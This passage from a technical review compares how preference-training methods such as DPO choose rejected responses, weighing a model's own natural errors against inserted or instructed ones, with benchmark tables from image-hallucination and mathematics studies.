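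Their experiments also concern the chosen responses. In their method, OPA-DPO (on-policy alignment DPO), GPT-4V corrects the model's descriptions with as few changes as possible. The model first learns to imitate these corrections and a set of reference answers, which makes both more probable. DPO then uses them as chosen responses and the model's uncorrected descriptions as rejected ones. For the 7B model, the response-level score on Object HalBench was 13.0 with the imitation step and 23.0 without it. The rejected responses were the model's own in both cases, and none of the paper's ablations replaces them with inserted errors.

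The imitation step alone, which used no rejected responses, cut the score from 55.7 to 28.0. This was more than half of OPA-DPO's total improvement.

### Published scores for one model

The only remaining support for the claim about inserted errors is a comparison between complete methods. Nam and Jeong tabulate many of them for LLaVA-1.5-7B, including their own, ViPSy. The first two columns of numbers are response-level hallucination scores, where lower is better. CV-Bench tests general visual skills such as counting and judging distance, and higher is better.

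| Method | Rejected response | Object HalBench | AMBER | CV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 51.3 | 36.8 | 61.9 |
| HALVA | Inserted error | 41.3 | 33.3 | 61.3 |
| HA-DPO | Model's own error, reworded by GPT-4 | 39.0 | 30.9 | 61.4 |
| POVID | Inserted error, plus distorted images | 31.6 | 28.7 | 62.6 |
| RLAIF-V | Model's own error | 8.6 | 15.8 | 42.4 |
| OPA-DPO | Model's own error | 8.6 | 13.7 | 59.5 |
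| SENTINEL | Model's own error | 5.3 | 13.6 | 61.9 |
| ViPSy | Model's own error, written with a hint | 4.0 | 9.6 | 64.4 |

The gap is large, and the four best methods all train against errors in the model's own words. In HA-DPO, GPT-4 finds and corrects hallucinations in the model's descriptions, so the errors are real, but HA-DPO did worse than POVID. HSA-DPO also corrects the model's own descriptions, and it reduced the 13B model's score on Object HalBench from 44.6 to 5.0. Correcting real errors can therefore produce results near the best or the worst in the comparison.

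TPR is also hard to classify. Nam and Jeong group it with POVID and HALVA because it edits responses topic by topic, but the replacement text comes from the model itself. It scored 11.0 on Object HalBench, much closer to the scores of the methods that sample whole responses. Perhaps the source of the errors matters more than whether the response was edited.

The rest of the recipe varies at least as much as the rejected responses do.

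| Method | Chosen response | Editor or judge | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALVA | Correct description | GPT-4V | 21,500 |
| POVID | Reference answer | GPT-4V | 17,000 |
| RLAIF-V | Model's own | Another open model | 16,000 or 83,000 |
| OPA-DPO | GPT-4V's correction, or a reference answer | GPT-4V | 4,800 |
| SENTINEL | Model's own sentence | Two object detectors | 8,600 |
| ViPSy | Model's own | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 7,000 |

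The first figure for RLAIF-V comes from Yang and colleagues, and the second from Lu and colleagues. Data size can't explain the ranking, since the three methods with the least data are among the best. Training time might explain some of it. RLAIF-V used four rounds of DPO, each with four passes through the data, while SENTINEL and ViPSy used a single pass. ViPSy also updated the part of the model that processes images, which SENTINEL did not.

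Scores for the same model vary widely between papers. When Yang and colleagues retested the released POVID model, they got a score of 50.7, against 55.7 for the untrained model. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which introduces SENTINEL, reports 33.4 for POVID, close to Nam and Jeong's 31.6. Depending on the table, training on inserted errors either made very little difference or removed over a third of the model's hallucinated descriptions. Scores for RLAIF-V range from 7.8 to 20.8 across the four papers. For Qwen2-VL-7B before any of this training, Lu and colleagues report 44.4 and Peng and colleagues report 14.3. Only scores from the same table can be usefully compared, but POVID does much worse than RLAIF-V in all four papers.

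Hallucination scores also don't measure side effects. RLAIF-V lowered the model's score on CV-Bench by almost 20 points and its accuracy on HallusionBench, a set of yes-or-no questions about images, from 46.8% to 35.1%. POVID caused no such drops. Training on the model's own errors doesn't have to cause them either, since SENTINEL and ViPSy maintained or improved both scores.

### Pairs made from the model's own sentences

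SENTINEL works one sentence at a time. Peng and colleagues found that removing hallucinated objects from the second sentence of a description made them less common in later sentences, so they train the model to avoid the first hallucination.

1. The model looks at an image and writes several candidates for the next sentence of a description.
2. A program extracts the objects that each sentence mentions, and two object detectors look for them in the image. An object counts as hallucinated only if both detectors fail to find it. If they disagree, the method ignores the object.
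3. A sentence with a hallucinated object becomes the rejected response. The chosen response is a sound sentence that refers to something already in the description.
4. The sound sentence joins the description, and the process repeats from there.

DPO then compares only the two sentences, given the same image and preceding text. Ordinary DPO on pairs of whole descriptions scored 10.1 on Object HalBench, compared with 4.3 for the same number of sentence pairs.

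In one ablation, Peng and colleagues tested whether a hallucination's wording matters apart from its content. They had GPT-4 rewrite both sentences of every pair in a different style without changing their content, which made both sentences less probable under the model. If a rejected response had to be in the model's own words, training on the rewritten pairs should have failed, but the score only rose from 4.3 to 4.8. Nam and Jeong ran ViPSy five times and found a standard deviation of about 0.5 on the same score, so the difference could easily be chance. The drop on MM-Vet, a test of general ability, was somewhat clearer, from 32.6 to 31.3.

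This result is encouraging for developers whose instructed errors resemble the model's natural mistakes but not its wording. It also means that GPT-4's rewriting probably isn't the reason for HA-DPO's weak result. However, the experiment changed the chosen and rejected sentences together. If only the rejected sentence had an unusual style, the model might learn to avoid that style.

Accurate labels mattered much more. The score was 6.6 when the two detectors had to agree, and 12.3 or 14.3 in the same test when only one was used, depending on the detector. Some of the gap between finished methods may therefore come from how well each identifies hallucinations.

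Another ablation changed the text that came before each pair. The score was 4.3 when that text was free of hallucinations, 8.6 when it was the model's ordinary description, and 14.3 when it already contained hallucinations. The ordinary description is closest to what the model would write in use, so the most representative errors weren't the best to learn from. The first error in a chain of hallucinations may be more useful for training than the more numerous errors that follow it.

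ViPSy has the model generate whole descriptions with the help of a hint about what is in the image. To produce the hint, the model first writes eight captions for the image, and an image generator draws a new picture from each. A judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, compares each new picture with the original and lists what they share, and the combined list becomes the hint. With the hint in the prompt, the model writes eight descriptions, and the judge picks the best and the worst. The judge's instructions favour a worst description whose false details are plausible. Nam and Jeong then remove the hint and train on the pair with the original prompt.

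The model is never told to err, though its prompt differs slightly from the ordinary one by including a hint. The hint seems to help, because the response-level score on Object HalBench was 4.0 with it and 7.6 without it. The choice of judge made little difference, with scores between 3.3 and 4.0 across three models.

Which model wrote the descriptions made a big difference. Nam and Jeong kept the images, hints and judge the same and changed only the writer:

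| Writer of both responses | Object HalBench | AMBER |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (the model in training) | 4.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 21.6 | 18.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 29.6 | 25.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 30.6 | 24.3 |

The other models' errors were also natural, since nobody had asked for them. Yet when two of the three replacement models wrote the rejected responses, LLaVA scored close to the 31.6 it reached with POVID's inserted errors. Training on another model's natural errors may be no better than training on inserted ones.

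But this ablation also replaced the chosen responses. A stronger model might describe details that LLaVA can't detect, and training LLaVA to prefer such descriptions could encourage it to guess. Stronger models also hallucinate less, so even the worst of eight descriptions may contain few errors. Neither problem depends on whether the rejected response came from LLaVA's own distribution. An experiment that kept LLaVA's chosen responses and took only the rejected ones from GPT-5 mini would help show whether the source of the rejected responses matters.

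Most of this evidence comes from a model that hallucinates often by current standards. In Nam and Jeong's tests, ViPSy lowered the Object HalBench score only from 9.0 to 7.6 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 5.6 to 5.0 for Kimi-VL-A3B.

### Inserting hallucinations that look real

Lu and colleagues offer the best counter-evidence to the claim that models learn little from inserted errors. They agree that careless insertion fails, but think a model can learn from inserted hallucinations that resemble real ones. Their method, APASI, imitates three known patterns. Models tend to hallucinate objects that often appear alongside the ones in the picture, they rely too much on the preceding text, and they hallucinate more towards the end of a description.

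The researchers checked the first pattern on LLaVA's own descriptions and found that about 68% of the objects it hallucinated were among the five that most often appear with some object actually in the image.

To make a pair, the model describes an image, and its description becomes the chosen response without any checking. A program then picks about a fifth of the sentences to replace, favouring later ones. For each one, it looks up an object, such as a table, that the description doesn't mention but that often appears with the objects it does mention. The program gives the model the opening "There is a table", and the model finishes the sentence without seeing the image. The description with the new sentences in place of the old ones is the rejected response.

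The program checks the new object against the description, not the image, so some inserted objects may be in the image. This would make those pairs wrong.

With 23,000 pairs, APASI lowered LLaVA's response-level score on Object HalBench from 51.0 to 38.1, about as much as deleting the fifth sentence of every description would have. Three rounds of training, with new pairs each time, lowered it to 31.7, and a single round with 130,000 pairs lowered it to 23.2. APASI doesn't use people, detectors or a stronger model to identify errors.

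Its ablations are more informative than its headline scores, because most of them change only the rejected response.

| How the rejected response differs from APASI's | Response-level | Mention-level |
|---|---|---|
| (Untrained model) | 51.0 | 13.7 |
| No difference | 38.1 | 9.2 |
| No preference for later sentences | 39.7 | 9.7 |
| Random absent object instead of a likely companion | 44.4 | 12.2 |
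| Swapped object words instead of a new sentence | 49.6 | 13.5 |
| Blind sentence with no object named | 66.7 | 21.0 |

Choosing a likely object improved results by 12.9 points, compared with 6.6 for a random object. Swapping single words produced almost no improvement. In the paper's example, "car" replaces "kite", so the description has a man holding a car with long streamers, a mistake that an image model is unlikely to make. So how the errors are created matters a great deal, and those closer to real hallucinations worked better. Position made the least difference, 1.6 points, which may be due to chance.

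When Lu and colleagues used the reference answers as the chosen responses instead of the model's descriptions, the response-level score stayed at 38.1. This doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues, who count a reference answer as on-policy if the model has already trained on it, as LLaVA had here.

The amount of inserted text also mattered. Replacing 20% of sentences gave a score of 38.1, while replacing 60% gave 46.4. Lu and colleagues found that rejected responses with fewer replacements were more probable under the model and harder to tell from the chosen ones. This fits the theory that probable rejected responses are preferable, although one false sentence in five may simply be a clearer lesson than three. At 10% the score rose to 49.2, but only because about half of the descriptions then had no replaced sentence.

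Results from the HalluScope benchmark help explain why the random objects did worse. *When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) used the benchmark to ask models about objects that weren't in an image. On one half of the benchmark, LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly denied that a random object was present 91.1% of the time, but it was right only 54.6% of the time when the absent object would suit the scene. Training the model against random objects therefore mostly corrects a mistake it seldom makes.

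None of APASI's ablations uses the model's own hallucinations as rejected responses, so they can't show how much is lost by using instructed errors instead. The loss looks large in comparison with SENTINEL, which lowered LLaVA's score to 4.3 with 8,600 pairs, while APASI lowered it only to 23.2 with 130,000. But SENTINEL uses two detectors to confirm which sentences are true, whereas APASI's chosen responses keep any hallucinations the model wrote. The detectors may therefore explain more of the difference than the origin of the errors does.

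### When the question causes the mistake

Khayatan and colleagues also show that a prompt can cause a mistake without an instruction to make one. They asked models about a detail of an absent object, such as "What is the color of the chair?" for a room that has no chair. LLaVA-1.5-7B pointed out the false assumption in only 6.3% of cases. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer model, did so in 64.8%. When asked directly whether such objects were present, it correctly said no in 81.5% of cases, so it could evidently tell that the object was absent in many of the cases where it accepted the false assumption.

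These mistakes are hard to class as either instructed or naturally occurring. The question's wording causes them, much as a flawed instruction would, but a user could easily ask such a question in good faith. As with an instructed error, the hallucinated answer may become off-policy if the developer stores it with a neutral question instead of the misleading one.

As a remedy, Khayatan and colleagues propose HalluVL-DPO, which trains models on a generated dataset of grounded and hallucinated answers and gives more weight to pairs estimated to be more informative. They report that it substantially reduces the mistakes caused by false assumptions, and that scores on other tests of hallucination and visual ability stay the same or improve. A deliberately constructed dataset can therefore correct a weakness that it closely targets.

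### Errors from missing evidence

Developers can also provoke mistakes by hiding part of the input. POVID does this by distorting images to bring out the model's own hallucinations, though it also has GPT-4V write new ones. APASI has the model complete the inserted sentence without the image.

In APASI's worst-performing ablation, hiding the input was the only source of error. The blind model continued the description without being given an object to mention, and training on the results worsened the response-level score from the untrained model's 51.0 to 66.7. Lu and colleagues explain that the new sentences were often true. In their example, the model correctly wrote that the kite was flying high in the sky. It could still infer enough about the image from the earlier sentences to make a safe guess, so DPO trained the model against true statements.

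In VideoPASTA's frame ablation, by contrast, most of the benefit appeared only when the rejected response came from fewer frames. The two results are compatible. A video model that sees one frame per second has no accurate description to work from, so it is more likely to make an error. VideoPASTA's filter would probably also have removed many responses like the sentence about the kite. TPO improved results on temporal questions without a flawed instruction, which also suggests that missing frames can produce useful errors about time.

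Hiding frames is practical for video because a developer can assume that the answer based on more evidence is the better one, without having to check either answer against the video. SENTINEL depends on detectors that can confirm whether an object is in a still image. Checking whether a cook cleaned the chillies before coating them is harder, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not work for video hallucinations that require long-term reasoning. However, APASI's failure suggests that the assumption behind hiding frames also needs some checking.

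Training can also use a damaged input without collecting a mistake. In one part of OPA-DPO, Yang and colleagues pair the real image with a copy in which 30% of the pixels are hidden, and train the model to raise the probability of a correct description more for the real image than for the damaged one. Both sides of the comparison use the same text, so there is no rejected response that could fail to resemble a real error. Without this part of the training, the 7B model's mention-level score on Object HalBench rose from 4.3 to 9.9, and the share of AMBER descriptions in which it got stuck repeating itself rose from 0.6% to 15.7%.

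## Comparisons in text: mathematics, truthfulness and instruction following

In mathematics, a program can usually detect a wrong solution by comparing its final answer with the correct one. Developers can therefore collect a model's own mistakes far more easily than in image or video description. Text should therefore be a good setting for comparing those mistakes with deliberately instructed ones, although few studies vary only the rejected response.

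### Rewriting good answers to contain errors

*SeaPO* reports some of the best results for staged errors. It starts from UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts with four answers each, written by various models and scored by GPT-4. Usually, the best answer becomes the chosen response and one of the other three is picked at random as the rejected response. SeaPO keeps the same chosen response, but creates the rejected one by having the model in training rewrite the chosen response to contain an error of correctness (such as a wrong fact or calculation), an error of logic or a hallucination. The main runs use all three error types in equal parts.

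Most of the experiments use KTO, a method related to DPO that trains models on single answers marked good or bad and doesn't need pairs. The table gives each model's average over seven scores.

| Model | Untrained | UltraFeedback's rejected responses | SeaPO's rejected responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.1 | 48.1 | 51.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 57.3 | 58.4 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.3 | 65.7 | 70.2 |
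| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.3 | 71.5 | 73.3 |

With DPO instead of KTO, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 64.8 on UltraFeedback's rejected responses and 69.4 on SeaPO's, so the advantage doesn't depend on KTO.

Two of the seven scores come from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true answers over common misconceptions. They account for 72% of Qwen2.5-7B's gain over the untrained model, and more than all of Llama3-8B's. Llama's two TruthfulQA scores rose by 18.8 and 14.3 points, but it lost 2.2 points on MATH, 2.9 on GSM8K and 5.6 on BBH, a test of reasoning. Without TruthfulQA, its average would have fallen from 62.6 to 61.0.

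TruthfulQA may also favour this kind of training. One of its scores is the share of probability the model gives to the true answers in a list of true and false ones. Lowering the probability of false statements improves that score even if the model would never have written them.

The main weakness of the comparison is its baseline. UltraFeedback's rejected responses are other models' answers, and many of them are probably acceptable, since the recipe is as likely to reject the second-best answer as the worst. A judge model, Qwen2.5-72B, found logical errors in 11,249 of the original answers and in 45,815 of the rewritten ones. SeaPO's labels are therefore more often correct, an advantage it shares with RLCD. The experiment doesn't show how Qwen's own mistakes would have compared as rejected responses.

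### How bad the error should be

*SeaPO* also varied the severity of the errors in training Qwen2.5-7B, without naming a type.

| Severity | MATH | GSM8K | TruthfulQA (accuracy) | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.2 | 72.5 | 42.4 | 64.3 |
| Minor | 57.3 | 64.4 | 49.8 | 66.4 |
| Moderate | 56.7 | 67.6 | 52.3 | 67.4 |
| Major | 56.6 | 70.8 | 55.6 | 68.5 |
| Critical | 53.3 | 62.1 | 45.7 | 64.4 |

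Rejected answers with critical errors, which make an answer almost entirely wrong, produced essentially no improvement. These answers were also badly written. A judge that ignored factual errors and scored only qualities such as structure and fluency gave them 3.46 out of 10, compared with 6.51 for answers with major errors and 6.87 for UltraFeedback's answers. The model could therefore have distinguished the answers with critical errors from the chosen ones by style alone.

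Rejected responses with major errors gave the best average score, but those with minor errors did slightly better on MATH, and GSM8K scores fell below the untrained model's at every severity level. The best severity probably depends on the task.

Naming the type of error made little difference in mathematics. A plain request for an error raised MATH to 56.6, about the same as the full mixture's 56.5. Some other results are erratic. On GSM8K, logic errors alone gave 71.8 and correctness errors alone gave 69.6, while the two together gave 79.8. It's hard to see why combining them would add at least eight points. The paper reports no repeat runs, so part of the difference may be chance variation in training.

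Hallucinations were the most useful single error type, averaging 69.9, although they can be unlike anything the model would write. In one example, the rewritten answer replaces atoms with tiny invisible fairies that dance. *SeaPO* also reports that outputs tend to be noticeably shorter when hallucinations are injected. If the rejected responses are shorter than the chosen ones, the model can improve its score on the pairs by learning to avoid short answers, even if it learns nothing about truth.

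Another ablation varied the model that inserted the errors. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 66.4 with errors from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 70.2 with its own errors and 71.0 with errors from a 72-billion-parameter model. Evidently the errors didn't have to come from the model being trained. But another model wrote the original UltraFeedback answers, which make up most of the text in the rewritten ones, so even Qwen2.5-7B's own errors appear in text that may be off-policy.

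### Edited and sampled mistakes in mathematics

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, come closer to a direct comparison. Their method, RISE, trains a model on both edited and sampled mistakes, and they also tested each kind separately.

1. The model writes five solutions to a problem. One solution with the right final answer and one with a wrong answer form a sampled pair.
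2. The same model edits a step of the right solution to introduce a small error, such as a wrong number or a missing term. It changes only about ten tokens. The original step and the edited one form an edited pair.
3. DPO compares whole solutions in the sampled pairs and single steps in the edited pairs. An extra term in the loss supports the chosen response if its probability falls below the reference model's.

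The researchers took their five types of error from the models' own solutions. GPT-4o classified about 75% of Qwen2-7B's errors on MATH as one of these types, and its classifications matched a manual check on 46 of 50 samples. The edited errors therefore resemble real ones in type, though not necessarily in where they occur or in confidence.

| Training | Qwen2-7B, GSM8K | Qwen2-7B, MATH | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH |
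|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 52.2 | 84.0 | 48.3 |
| Sampled mistakes only | 88.3 | 58.2 | 86.8 | 49.9 |
| Edited mistakes only | 88.0 | 58.1 | 86.6 | 50.3 |
| Both | 88.4 | 59.9 | 87.9 | 51.0 |

Sampled and edited mistakes worked equally well as rejected responses. MATH has 5,000 test problems, so each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, and no gap between the two kinds is larger than that. Training on both kinds gave the best scores, but it also used more pairs.

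The comparison isn't quite even, because the edited pairs isolate the faulty step and the sampled pairs don't. A wrong solution often starts with several correct steps, and DPO lowers the probability of those too. Sampled mistakes might have produced better results than edited ones if their pairs had also isolated the first wrong step. Llama was also trained on three edited pairs per problem but only one sampled pair.

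Most of the improvement in mathematics may have come from the correct solutions, which could explain why the origin of the mistakes mattered so little. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B to imitate the chosen solutions, with no rejected responses, it scored 87.8 on GSM8K and 59.1 on MATH. The MATH score was higher than with either kind of pair alone.

Imitation made the model worse at other tasks. Its score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 43.9 to 31.1, and its accuracy on logic puzzle cells fell from 21.5 to 12.5. RISE raised both scores slightly. DPO on sampled pairs alone also avoided the large losses, so edited errors weren't necessary to prevent them. DPO's link to the reference model may have prevented the losses, rather than the rejected responses themselves.

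### Did real mistakes become rarer?

Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4o count the errors in the trained models' solutions. RISE reduced wrong substitutions and missing terms, but DPO on sampled pairs alone did not. This is the kind of evidence needed to support the theory, because the model made fewer real errors of the same types as the staged errors used in training. Other errors, mainly misunderstandings of the problem, increased with both methods, though slightly less with RISE.

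The type of edit had only a small effect on MATH scores. Models trained on sets in which one type predominated scored 58.6 to 59.0, compared with 59.9 for a random mixture and 59.7 for a generic instruction to introduce an error without naming a type. Perhaps there are few ways to spoil a single step of a calculation, and most of them resemble ordinary mistakes.

Edited steps are almost identical to the originals, which could be a problem under Razin and colleagues' theory of likelihood displacement. Xu and colleagues added the extra loss term for this reason, but removing it lowered scores by only 0.2 to 0.5 points, so the similarity did little harm, at least in this setting.

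In another experiment, sampling more solutions per problem gave more problems with both a right and a wrong solution, yet training on the larger set made the model worse. The researchers suspect that the model nearly always gets the additional problems right or nearly always gets them wrong. A natural error that appears once in dozens of tries may be about as useless to train against as an instructed error that the model would be unlikely to make on its own.

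RISE also helped less on a better model. Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.4 on MATH before training, 75.0 after DPO on sampled pairs and 75.1 after RISE.

*SeaPO* starts from the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model but reports a score of only 47.2 on MATH before preference training. On GSM8K, it reports 72.5, compared with 91.8 in the other paper. *SeaPO* scores by exact match, so it may have marked many correct answers wrong because of their format. Part of its nine-point gain on MATH could then come from the model learning to present its answers differently.

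### The model's own wrong solutions

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning by Eight-Fold*, looked for the step where a model's own solution goes wrong. They sampled wrong solutions from the model and estimated the value of each step by completing the solution from there several times. The first bad step is where the chance of reaching the right answer drops. Training with this information improved on training with correct solutions alone by about as much as using eight times the data. The experiment varied whether training included rejected solutions and how precisely it located the fault. It didn't compare the model's natural mistakes with deliberate ones.

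In *Step-DPO*, Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) used the first wrong step in a solution as the rejected response. They sampled solutions, kept those with a wrong final answer, and used GPT-4 or people to find the first error. The model then continued from the correct steps before the error until it reached the right answer, and the first step of a successful continuation became the chosen response.

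With 5,000 pairs, this raised a Qwen2-7B model from 54.8 to 55.8 on MATH, while DPO on whole solutions reached 55.0. It raised a 72-billion-parameter model from 61.7 to 64.1, while DPO reached 62.5. Isolating the error therefore helped, which supports the suspicion that RISE's sampled pairs were at a disadvantage.

Step-DPO is also a source for the claim that self-generated data works better than outside text. Its experiment replaced the model's own correct step with GPT-4's correction of the wrong one, and the score fell from 55.8 to 55.1. The rejected step was the model's own mistake in both conditions, so the result concerns chosen responses, as does Yang and colleagues' argument about image models. The gap is also only about one standard error.

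RISE and Step-DPO can be compared at 72 billion parameters, where both started from Qwen2-72B-Instruct and drew on the same set of problems. Step-DPO scored 70.8 on MATH and RISE scored 69.8, while both scored 94.0 on GSM8K. Step-DPO's precisely located natural mistakes therefore did about as well as RISE's combination of edited and sampled ones. At 7 billion parameters, Xu and colleagues report that RISE clearly outperformed Step-DPO, 59.9 to 55.8, but the two methods started from different fine-tuned versions of Qwen2-7B.

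Later methods extend this approach. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) trains on every step instead of only the first wrong one, using rewards from a model that scores steps automatically. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes two methods for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks. CSO looks for critical steps in an agent's failed attempts and tests alternatives by letting the agent continue from them. CausalFlow changes steps to find out which one caused the failure. Both keep the agent's real mistake and search for a correction that works.

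Deliberate errors are also still in use. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes Step-Controlled DPO, which generates wrong solutions whose errors begin at a step chosen in advance. The survey says that step-level methods in general, including targeted error insertion, lead to more faithful reasoning than training on final answers alone, but it doesn't rank these methods by the origin of their errors.

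### When a model's own answers help

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) made a broader case for on-policy data in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. They found that sampling from the current policy generally improved results, as did using a loss that lowers the probability of some responses, which they call a negative gradient. Sampling new pairs from the policy changes the chosen response as well as the rejected one, so this isn't specifically evidence for using natural mistakes as rejected responses.

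*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* shows that the advantage of on-policy data depends on the model. The researchers ran DPO with either UltraFeedback's answers or pairs sampled from the policy, and used the preference model PairRM to label both. The table shows the change in length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The last column shows how often PairRM preferred the policy's own answers to UltraFeedback's before that round of training.

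| Model before the round | UltraFeedback pairs | On-policy pairs | Own answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +3.1 | +9.5 | 62% |
| Zephyr-7B | +12.7 | +5.6 | 40% |
| Zephyr-7B after a round of UltraFeedback pairs | +3.0 | +12.5 | 66% |
| Phi-2 | +0.2 | −1.6 | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +1.8 | −0.6 | 35% |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.5 | −0.8 | 22% |

On-policy pairs worked better when the model's own answers were already better than UltraFeedback's. The researchers turn this into a test that a developer can run before training. If PairRM usually ranks the outside answers higher, the developer should use those, and otherwise sample from the policy. The test failed once among the three main models. After a first round of on-policy pairs, PairRM ranked Zephyr's own answers higher 58% of the time, yet UltraFeedback pairs then added 8.5 points and on-policy pairs only 5.5.

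They explain this by proposing that alignment has two stages. A model first needs varied examples to learn what people prefer, and later needs high-quality ones. They tested this by training Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were higher in quality than UltraFeedback's but less varied. The Llama pairs added 5.4 points to the original Zephyr, compared with 12.7 from UltraFeedback. After a round of training on UltraFeedback, the Llama pairs added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 from another round of UltraFeedback.

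These results aren't evidence against using natural mistakes as rejected responses. A weak model like Phi-2 makes plenty of mistakes but writes few good answers, so the better of two of its samples may not be worth imitating. A developer could use answers from another source as the chosen responses and still reject Phi-2's own mistakes. The experiments can't show whether that would work better, because they always changed the chosen and rejected responses together.

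### How much the rejected response matters

Pan and colleagues varied the chosen and rejected responses one at a time. They used a reward model to rank five responses to each prompt, then trained an eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on different pairs of these responses. The results are for UltraFeedback prompts, and all scores are averages over three runs.

| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
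|---|---|---|---|---|
| (untrained) | – | 12.7 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| Best | Second best | 33.6 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| Second worst | Worst | 25.8 | 56.1 | 79.3 |

Improving the chosen response from second worst to best added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. Changing the rejected response over a similar range changed the score by 2.9 points. With prompts from another dataset, Open Assistant 2, the quality of the rejected response had no consistent effect.

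Their theory offers a reason. If the data pair chosen and rejected responses at random for each prompt, the policy that minimises DPO's loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Here $\pi_w(y)$ and $\pi_l(y)$ are the frequencies of answer $y$ among the chosen and rejected responses. With β at 0.1, an answer half as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones becomes about 1,000 times rarer, relative to an answer equally common in both.

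Pan and colleagues argue that two sets of rejected responses can lead to similar policies if they differ only in answers that are rare among the chosen responses, because the ratio of chosen to rejected frequency is low for those answers either way. This holds for a mistake that appears in both rejected sets. If one set omits the mistake entirely, the ratio is no longer low, and if the chosen responses omit it too, the ratio is zero divided by zero. The data then contain no direct information about that mistake. A set of deliberately instructed errors can easily omit mistakes in this way.

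A second result is that when the chosen responses are fixed, the rejected ones are sampled continually from the policy during training, and β is small, preference training is nearly the same as supervised training on the chosen responses plus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Lowering the probability of all of a model's samples, in proportion to how often it writes them, has no effect on average because the probabilities must still add up to 1. In the experiment on UltraFeedback prompts, the two kinds of training scored 37.6 and 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and were within a point of each other on four other tests.

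This might seem to make on-policy rejected responses pointless. But the theorem covers all of the model's samples, right and wrong. If a developer rejects only the wrong ones, their effects no longer cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) \,\big|\, y \text{ is wrong}\big] = \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\text{wrong})$$

The left side is the average direction that raises the probability of a wrong sample. The right side is the direction that raises $P_\theta(\text{wrong})$, the model's total probability of answering wrongly. Training against freshly sampled mistakes therefore pushes down the overall error rate, as long as DPO gives the pairs similar weights. In the four-answer example, B would be the rejected response 60% of the time, C 40% and D almost never. Staged errors don't have this property unless they occur in the same proportions as the real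 ones. Natural mistakes also gradually lose it if the developer collects them once and the policy then changes.

An experiment by Pan and colleagues suggests that the origin of rejected responses may matter in practice. They added rejected responses sampled from the policy to data from other models, while the average quality of the chosen responses stayed the same. With 10% on-policy data, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 and GSM8K rose from 80.8 to 82.2, but TruthfulQA fell from 58.6 to 56.7. The 4.9-point gain on AlpacaEval 2 is larger than the effect of changing the quality of the rejected response. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain, and the gain was only 1.9 points when the chosen responses were poor. The added responses varied in quality and were not confirmed to be mistakes.

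### Learning from the gap between two answers

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* gives less importance to the chosen response. In its main experiment, the researchers trained the same Tülu 3 model to prefer answers by Qwen2.5-3B to answers by Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model's average over 11 tests rose from 57.2 to 63.4, while training on the original Tülu 3 data, which came from stronger models, gave 63.0. The larger model's answer was always the chosen one, without any check that it was better. GPT-4o agreed with that choice 80.5% of the time.

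DPO can push a model well past its chosen responses, although Pan and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect a model to become much better than them. In a simple experiment, Llama-3.2-3B wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer before training and 81.1 after DPO training to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two. Supervised training on the three-heading answers instead lowered the average from 5.9 to 4.4, and DPO on pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged.

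This is encouraging for instructed errors, because a model can learn from the difference between two answers even if it would have written neither. But the model also took the one consistent difference in the pairs to an extreme. If instructed errors are consistently shorter or more oddly phrased than the chosen responses, DPO may exaggerate those differences too.

The difference in quality between chosen and rejected responses also has to be large enough. In 21 datasets built from pairs of Qwen2.5 models, GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 to 5. Training results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Once the chosen responses were about as good as the policy's own, improving them further had little effect.

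This partly reconciles the two papers. Pan and colleagues may have found a small effect of rejected quality because most of their quality gaps between chosen and rejected responses were already so wide that widening them further didn't help. The papers' findings still conflict on the value of very good chosen responses, and their quality scales are too different for an exact comparison.

Two of the 21 datasets made the model worse. Both paired chosen answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with rejected answers from its 32- or 14-billion-parameter versions. The rejected answers were much better than what the policy could write, and the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell during training. The researchers suspect that DPO was suppressing good behaviour. An answer from another model can therefore be worse than the chosen one and still make a poor rejected response,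 because too little is wrong with it.

In a smaller experiment, Llama-3.1-8B learned to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, whose errors occurred naturally. Its average over eight tests rose only slightly, from 63.9 to 64.3. When the preference was reversed, the average fell to 63.2 instead.

### Should the errors match the student's?

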